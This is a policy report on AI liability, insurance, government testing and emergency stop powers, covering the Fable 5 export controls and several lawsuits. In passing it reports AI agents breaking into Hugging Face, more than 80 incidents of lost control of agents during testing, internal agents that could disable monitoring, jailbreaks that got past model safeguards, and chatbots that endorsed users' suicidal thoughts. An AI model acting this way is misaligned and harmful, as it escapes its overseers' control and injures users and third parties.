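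To prove a design defect, a claimant typically has to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. Claimants often do this by pointing to a safer design that was practical at the time. This is harder with a model whose behaviour comes from training, because no engineer decided that it should help this particular attacker. Claimants can more easily point to something the developer left out, such as a filter, or to a rival's model that refuses the same request. OpenAI disputes that these rules apply to it, arguing in the Florida litigation that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

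The rule most favourable to victims is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. If your neighbour's pet tiger bites you, he has to pay however good the cage was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. The patient's family would still have to prove causation and loss, but not that the developer was careless. Courts keep this rule for uncommon activities that are risky even when people are careful. Using a chatbot is common, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so whether the rule applies depends largely on which activity a judge considers.

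| Claim | What the claimant must prove | A hard step with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation, loss | Which precaution the developer should have taken |
| Product liability | A product, a defect, causation, loss | Whether a model is a product, and what a safer design would be |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | An abnormally dangerous activity, causation, loss | Whether AI development qualifies |

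Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution a court would expect owes nothing for any harm that still occurs, so it can ignore the remaining danger when deciding whether to train a model at all. Under strict liability, it has to count that danger as a cost, and it can lower the cost by inventing precautions that courts don't yet expect.

### Damages a company can't pay

Even perfect liability rules would not fully deter a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The company can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, and a suit against it would have a 50% chance of succeeding. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay only 0.01 × 0.5 × $20 billion = $100 million.

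A precaution that removes the risk costs $300 million. It is well worth taking for society because it would avoid $1 billion of expected harm. But it would save the company only $100 million, so if the company considers only its own money, it will take the risk.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court could award. In this example, that matters more than the difficulty of winning a suit, as the expected damages show:

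| | Suit succeeds half the time | Suit always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Company can pay $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| Company can pay $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

Strict liability would make claims easier to win, but that is not enough for the largest accidents, where the company can't pay for all the harm. If it can pay only $20 billion, it won't take the precaution even if every suit succeeds. It would take the precaution if it could pay in full, even if half the suits failed.

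How serious the problem is depends on the developer. Google's parent company could survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up several times over. Liability therefore puts the least pressure on the companies with the least to lose, including any that expect to run out of money unless they beat their competitors. Their owners can't lose more than they invested, because the law normally protects shareholders from a company's debts.

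### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for deciding when a society should rely on lawsuits and when on safety rules. Liability does better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because they can choose the cheapest precautions. It does worse when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued for it. The fourth consideration is administrative cost, which tends to favour liability because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to visit careful companies too.

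All of this favors liability when an AI tool gives a small business bad tax advice. The developer knows the product, the loss is modest, and the customer knows whom to sue. If somebody started a pandemic with a model's help, the developer might still know the most, but it couldn't pay the damages, and investigators might never learn that a model was involved. Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, with heavy regulation of serious hazards to health and the environment.

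He also built a formal model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), in which neither liability nor regulation works properly alone. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. More dangerous companies face greater expected liability, but the incentive is too weak because some companies escape suits or can't pay. Society generally does best with both, because the regulator can set a moderate minimum while liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. This is a reason to be wary of liability shields for certified developers, since a shield weakens the incentive to do more than the certifier requires.

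Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" for frontier AI until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He thinks the basic problem is the externality, and that liability addresses it directly. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for whatever prevents them, beyond running the tests a regulator orders. On Shavell's criteria, Weil's argument is stronger with respect to knowledge, but he still needs to address companies that can't pay.

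### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. A company can still pay after a small accident that reveals the same danger, so courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, in those cases.

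In the example, the company expects to pay $100 million for a danger that costs society $1 billion, which leaves a gap of $900 million. Suppose the same fault in the model also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, whose victims would win half their suits. Punitive damages of $18 billion for the minor accident would close the gap by adding 0.1 × 0.5 × $18 billion = $900 million to what the company expects to pay. If the $300 million precaution removes both dangers, it is now clearly worth buying. The company has just enough money to pay the award, so the threat is real.

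American courts could not easily make such an award today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages as the two main gaps in current law. Judges normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has held that punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the minor accident did $50 million of harm, an $18 billion award would be 360 times the compensation.

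A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% instead of 1%, the right award would be $180 million instead of $18 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of 100. The method also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a minor accident were 2%, the award would have to be $90 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. A company facing an $18 billion award for a minor accident also has a strong reason to hide it.

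Perhaps the most troubling possibility is that companies would prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million patch prevents the minor accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. A company that buys the patch no longer has to fear punitive damages. It faces only the original $100 million in expected damages, so it has no reason to spend $300 million on the precaution that would reduce the catastrophic risk. Weil accepts that this could happen. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to reduce the small harm further would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court that applied this test properly would refuse punitive damages where such a patch was available, so the company would gain nothing by using it to avoid them, but the $900 million gap in expected damages would remain.

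### The chatbot lawsuits

Most American cases so far concern harm to a chatbot's own users, which is easier to trace than a cyberattack because there is a record of the conversations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

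Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She also kept the company's founders and Google in the case. Google remained a defendant because the family had sufficiently alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the harms, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia.

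At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. No court will now decide that question in this case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with several similar suits. A settlement can compensate a family and cost a company money, but it doesn't set a precedent for later cases.

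OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered that twelve cases be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. Lawyers filed four more suits in October. Internet companies often defeat such claims with Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that this defence doesn't apply to ChatGPT's output, because OpenAI itself publishes it.

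State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and named Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on a single day in October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, those states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

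KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that on 1 December the families in San Francisco still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would help almost anyone who later sues a developer. A ruling that ChatGPT caused a particular user's death would help the victims of an attack less, because they never used the model and may be unable to find out what output the attacker received.

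### California's suit over the Hugging Face breach

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident fell below the reporting threshold of the state's AI safety law, so Bonta turned to two older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as safe roads or clean air.

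Neither requires Bonta to show that ChatGPT is a defective product. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. Part of his evidence for deception is that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

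The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, return money it improperly obtained, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalty would be $400,000 if a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but it could be far larger if she counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson under the same law by counting the company's deceptive marketing materials for pelvic mesh implants as violations.

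The order could matter more than the money, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. But the judge would have to decide what a safe test environment looks like, with no agency rule to guide her. Public nuisance is also an unpredictable claim. California courts used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused to let the state use it against an opioid maker.

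*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He has a point, at least about incentives, because Bonta drew on OpenAI's own reports, including one that its internal agents could disable monitoring. A developer that had published nothing would have given him less to use. But the claim about the 80 incidents penalizes incomplete disclosure. The case has barely begun, and OpenAI may yet get it dismissed or settle.

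### A new directive in Europe

European law settles some questions that American courts are still debating. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member country has to write it into its own law.

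The directive also lets a court order the company to hand over evidence once a claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court can then presume it, and the company has to disprove it. The family of the hospital patient would be better off under these rules than in most American courts, though a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference might still not count as "likely".

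Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. A developer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member country has removed that defence. The defence could cover many defects in frontier AI, because even the developers don't fully understand how their models work. It is also uncertain whether a model is defective merely because a criminal found it useful.

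In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. The directive would have let courts presume a causal link between a developer's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People whose losses fall outside the product rules still have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

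### How insurance could put a price on safety

A court judgment comes years after the harm, if at all, but a developer with insurance pays a premium every year. Before selling a policy, an insurer investigates the customer and estimates the claims it will have to pay, which is called underwriting. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion claim, expected claims are $100 million a year. If the insurer adds 30% for costs and profit, the premium is $130 million. A developer that could show it had halved the risk would pay $65 million.

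The insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that won't let it inspect the safeguards, or make the developer pay the first part of any loss, because a fully insured company might become more careless if someone else would pay. Tomei and colleagues point to cyberattack insurers, which charge less for good security and turn away customers whose security is too weak. They also describe owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs after insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters.

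Insurance premiums can only reflect the damages that courts might award. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* when a group advising California suggested insurance as a policy tool without saying enough about liability. If nobody can sue a developer successfully, its insurer expects no claims and has no reason to ask about the developer's safeguards.

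A company that can pay at most $20 billion has little reason to insure itself against a $100 billion judgment, since bankruptcy already protects it from the other $80 billion. Several proposals would therefore make insurance compulsory. In the running example, suppose the law requires $50 billion of cover on top of the company's own money. The expected payout rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × $70 billion = $350 million, of which the insurer would pay $250 million and the company $100 million. If the company takes the $300 million precaution, its premium should fall by at least $250 million and its own expected damages by $100 million, so the precaution saves more than it costs. The break-even point is $40 billion of cover, so requiring only $10 billion would not be enough.

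Those figures depend on the insurer noticing the precaution and lowering the premium. A flat premium would raise the developer's costs without making anyone safer.

According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil now proposes strict liability, punitive damages and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A model that could carry out a major cyberattack would then need more cover than one that couldn't, however much money its developer had, though somebody would still have to measure those capabilities.

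### Insurers instead of auditors

The Institute for Law and AI would replace developer-chosen verifiers with compulsory liability insurance, because a lenient insurer has to pay the claims.

This is an advantage, but insurers also want customers. Because catastrophes are rare, an insurer that charges too little can collect premiums for years without a claim, and its managers may have taken their bonuses and left by the time one comes. Insurers can also be judgment-proof. One that has $5 billion in capital and sells $50 billion of cover leaves most of the risk with other people. Before 2008 the insurance group AIG sold protection on mortgage securities. It couldn't honour that protection when the market collapsed, and the US government had to rescue it. A government that relied on insurers to oversee AI would have to estimate the possible losses itself to check that they held enough capital.

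An insurer also cares about reducing claims, which is different from reducing harm. Better filters reduce claims, but so do good lawyers and terms of service that waive customers' right to sue. If nobody could trace an attack back to the model, preventing it would save the insurer nothing.

Insurers may need auditors' help. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that governments license independent verification organizations as one way to make AI risks insurable. An insurer could hire the verifier, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when the developer hires it.

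### Losses that private insurers avoid

Many insurers are trying to sell less AI cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general business policies. CSIS wants regulators to step in before such exclusions become standard. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo see a business opportunity, and the Institute for Law and AI has published a fairly hopeful account of this new market, written by an employee of one of the start-ups.

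Part of the difficulty is that nobody has records of how often AI systems cause losses or how large those losses are, whereas a car insurer has records of millions of accidents. CSIS therefore proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. This would help with common failures such as bad advice or leaked data, but insurers couldn't learn much from it about the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

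Correlated losses, which happen all at once, would remain a problem even if insurers had more data. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $200 million. Now suppose all 1,000 customers built their products on the same model, so a single fault would affect them all. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need 50 times as much capital for the same average loss. Tomei and colleagues list such cascading failures among the obstacles to a working market. They suggest that insurers might pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster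 happens.

Insurers can also cap the payout on a single policy, and nearly always do. The cap protects them from unbounded losses, but the developer remains as judgment-proof as before for damages above the cap.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover nuclear power plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each plant must buy as much private insurance as it can get, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the resulting total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any damage above that.

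The shared layer gave nuclear operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the company that insures their property considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI catastrophes. The nuclear pool is spread over more than 90 reactors. To match it, each of the five leading AI developers would have to promise over $3 billion, which the largest could afford.

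Nuclear power is imperfect evidence for relying on insurance, however. A federal agency licenses and inspects every reactor, so nobody knows how well insurance would have worked alone. Private insurers also offer far less cover than AI would need. After decades of experience with a well-understood technology, they offer about $500 million per plant, while the company in the example needed $40 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost. A cap on liability also protects the industry from the losses that are hardest to deter.

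Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure these risks itself. Developers whose models exceeded a computing power threshold would have to join the programme and pay a fee based on how dangerous their models were. The government would estimate the danger by surveying experts, including the developers. Trout concedes that a government couldn't pay compensation after an existential catastrophe either. But developers would owe the fee whether or not anything went wrong, so it could discourage risk without a lawsuit, proof of causation or a solvent defendant. In the example, a $1 billion fee that fell to zero once the company took the $300 million precaution would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile. The fee would fall only if the surveyed experts recognised the improvement, however, and rival developers among them might be reluctant to acknowledge it.

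## Government testing, licensing and emergency orders

A developer that can afford the damages or the insurance premium may still release a dangerous model. A government can test the model and, if the law allows, forbid its release. In June 2026, American officials decided that a new Anthropic model was too dangerous for foreigners to use. They had almost no powers designed for testing or blocking models, so they relied on export law, and Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone.

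### From asking to forbidding

A government's involvement can range from asking to test a model to ordering it shut down.

| Tool | What officials must know | Power they use | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | How to test the model the company lends them | An agreement with the company | Decline or withdraw |
| Compulsory testing | Also, which models exist and what access to demand | A statutory right to access, backed by fines | Argue in court that the demand is unlawful or too broad |
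| Licensing before release | What counts as safe enough, for every covered model | A ban on release without permission | Appeal against a refusal |
| Order to correct | What the fault is and what would fix it | A statutory power to require changes | Dispute the fault or propose another repair |
| Order to stop | That the danger is serious enough to justify a halt | A power to suspend release or use | Ask for a hearing, then go to court, usually with the model still off |

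Licensing and stop orders both keep models off the market, but they have opposite effects when an agency can't tell whether a model is safe. Suppose an agency reviews 100 models and finds that 75 are safe and 2 are dangerous, but can't tell about the other 23. Under licensing, a company has to show that its model is safe, so 25 models stay off the market. If the agency can only issue stop orders, it has to show that a model is dangerous, so 98 go on sale. If 3 of the 23 uncertain models are dangerous, licensing keeps them off the market but also delays 20 safe ones.

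A developer might challenge a licensing law, like the one proposed in Congress, as a prior restraint on speech, since models produce text and code. American courts have accepted some licensing of speech when the standards are clear, the decisions are quick and the applicant can go to a judge, so the outcome would depend largely on the law's details.

An order to correct a fault works best when somebody can describe the fault, such as a known trick that gets past a filter. It's less useful against a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to remove.

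### Testing by invitation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, relies on developers' consent to test frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models for pre-release testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In late June, the White House was still urging Meta to join (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

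Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body within the government's science and technology department, also depends on developers' consent. Both institutes test models mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as finding software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. They also try to get round the models' safeguards. In a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the American testers tried publicly known tricks for doing this, called jailbreaks, and most of them worked.

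Developers have reasons to agree to testing. Government testers may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that a company doesn't, and a good result reassures customers. But neither institute can demand a model or see internal records without permission. If a developer offers three days of access when the testers want three weeks, the testers can only accept or decline. Neither institute can delay a launch, even if its testers find something alarming.

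### The EU can insist

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can examine a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It can demand documents from the developer and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, and can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission doesn't license models, so developers don't need its permission to release them.

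Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion for refusing access to a model, far more than California's maximum fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

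Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and let the company reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company could also avoid the Act by not offering its newest model in Europe. That would protect Europeans from some misuse of the model, but not from an attack launched elsewhere.

### A voluntary programme with secret rules

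The Trump administration chose a voluntary programme for the United States. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

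A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. This is meant to let operators of hospitals, banks and power grids use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get access to it. The programme doesn't address biological weapons or loss of control.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

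Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments. If they couldn't, Britain's institute might lose some of its access.

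Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework's contents. Developers would keep models in high-security environments during the 30-day review, restrict employees' access and log who used them. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single agency in charge. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and doesn't clearly define a national security risk. Companies that weren't invited to the White House briefings didn't know what the framework contained, so they couldn't prepare for a review or object to its terms.

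The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". What had happened to Anthropic in June makes that judgement easier to understand.

### Fable 5 goes off the market

Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards removed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either version. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

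According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model.

The letter didn't mention cybersecurity, but officials soon made clear that it was their concern. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak for Fable 5. David Sacks, the White House's former senior AI adviser, said the jailbreak allowed "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness", according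 to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard across the industry, new releases would essentially stop.

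The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of how serious the danger was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). But the Amazon researchers had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaws, and the government may have had evidence it didn't publish. Anthropic and the government also seem to have disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic thought no company could prevent every jailbreak, so it had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch people who used them.

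### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Nobody had used one to control access to an AI model before.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation names specific countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, including a Canadian programmer with no military ties.

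It's also doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A user in Toronto can send a question and receive an answer while the model weights stay on servers in the United States. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export unless it transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

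Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Existing rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished, machine-readable version of a program as an export of its source code, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct much of that code from it.

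Rozenshtein also suggests the argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking a request to translate a menu only if Anthropic's filters couldn't distinguish that request from one seeking controlled information. He still thought the order had a plausible legal basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

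### How the order ended

Six days after the letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of their own, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the decision was based on, whether Anthropic had been able to see the evidence and fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access. A developer would normally expect to know all this before losing its main product, or at least soon afterwards.

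On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers, at the government's request. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after a review of the security concerns.

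Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The specific terms of these commitments are secret. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

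Supporters of the order can point out that in 18 days, without a new law, the government obtained a better filter and closer cooperation from one of the most powerful AI companies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, defended the order at a House hearing in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that such letters, unlike licence applications, didn't require review by other departments. Developers that ignored the voluntary programme now knew that his bureau had "tools" at its disposal, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

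That remark also shows why critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. A company that declines to submit a model has to consider whether the government will send it a letter imposing controls. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had no say either.

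Of the five parts of accountability, Anthropic faced a consequence and made a correction, but it had no published standard to follow beforehand. The consequence was also poorly matched to the fault. If the problem was one jailbreak, an order to block it within a few days would have left most customers with a working model. As Rozenshtein notes, a ban on foreign employees could also have kept out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

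### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The main proposals since then differ on who may stop a model and when a judge gets involved.

| Power | Who decides | What the government must show | When a judge can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export control | Commerce Secretary | A risk to national security under export law | When somebody sues |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, except on constitutional claims |
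| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at Commerce's request | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Before the model stops |
| California's SB 27 | The legislature, for all very large developers | Nothing about a particular model | When the attorney general sues over a breach |

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The process has three steps:

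1. The Secretary reaches a preliminary view that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that.
2. He issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and he must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. He has to show the developer the information he relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
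3. He can then make a written finding and issue a final order for 90 days. He can renew it as often as he likes, but needs a new finding each time.

The order must describe any repair that could remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift the order once the danger has gone. The order also covers modified versions, so the developer can't evade it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, or $450 million over the life of a provisional order. Anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

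Anthropic would have been much better informed under these rules than it was in June. But it might not have got to court any sooner, because judges could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the Fable 5 controls did and then lapse without an ordinary court challenge. The hearing before any such challenge would be held by the Secretary who issued the order, or by an officer he chose. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary.

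The Secretary probably couldn't have used this power against Fable 5 on the public evidence. He would have needed to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a few minor software flaws that other models could also detect would hardly qualify.

The bill would also bar the president and every agency from using any other means to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This may leave a gap, because Lutnick's letter relied on the risk from foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could send a similar letter and deny acting to prevent an imminent catastrophe. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the Secretary's reason.

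### Anthropic's draft: convince a judge first

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the casualty or damage threshold in California's law, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

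After June, Anthropic had obvious reasons to want a judge to check the Commerce Secretary's power. It had said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and a court hearing would be fairer than a letter with a ninety-minute deadline.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, so going to court need not cause a long delay. The burden of proof is a bigger problem, because officials would have to prove an imminent danger while the model remained in use, and they might need evidence that only the developer has.

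The two bills could be combined. The Secretary could stop a model immediately to prevent a disaster, but the order would expire after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it. A company targeted for political reasons would then lose ten days of sales instead of 45.

### California's SB 27: limits on research

All these powers depend on somebody noticing that a particular model is dangerous. California's Senate Bill 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, would instead slow the research that produces more powerful models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but their paper, *Analyzing SB 27*, also describes its weaknesses in detail.

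From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that a very large developer could use for frontier AI research, including training and experiments. The cap would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year. The bill does not yet set the percentage. If it were 40%, a company that used 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research would have to move 20,000 of them to other work, such as serving customers.

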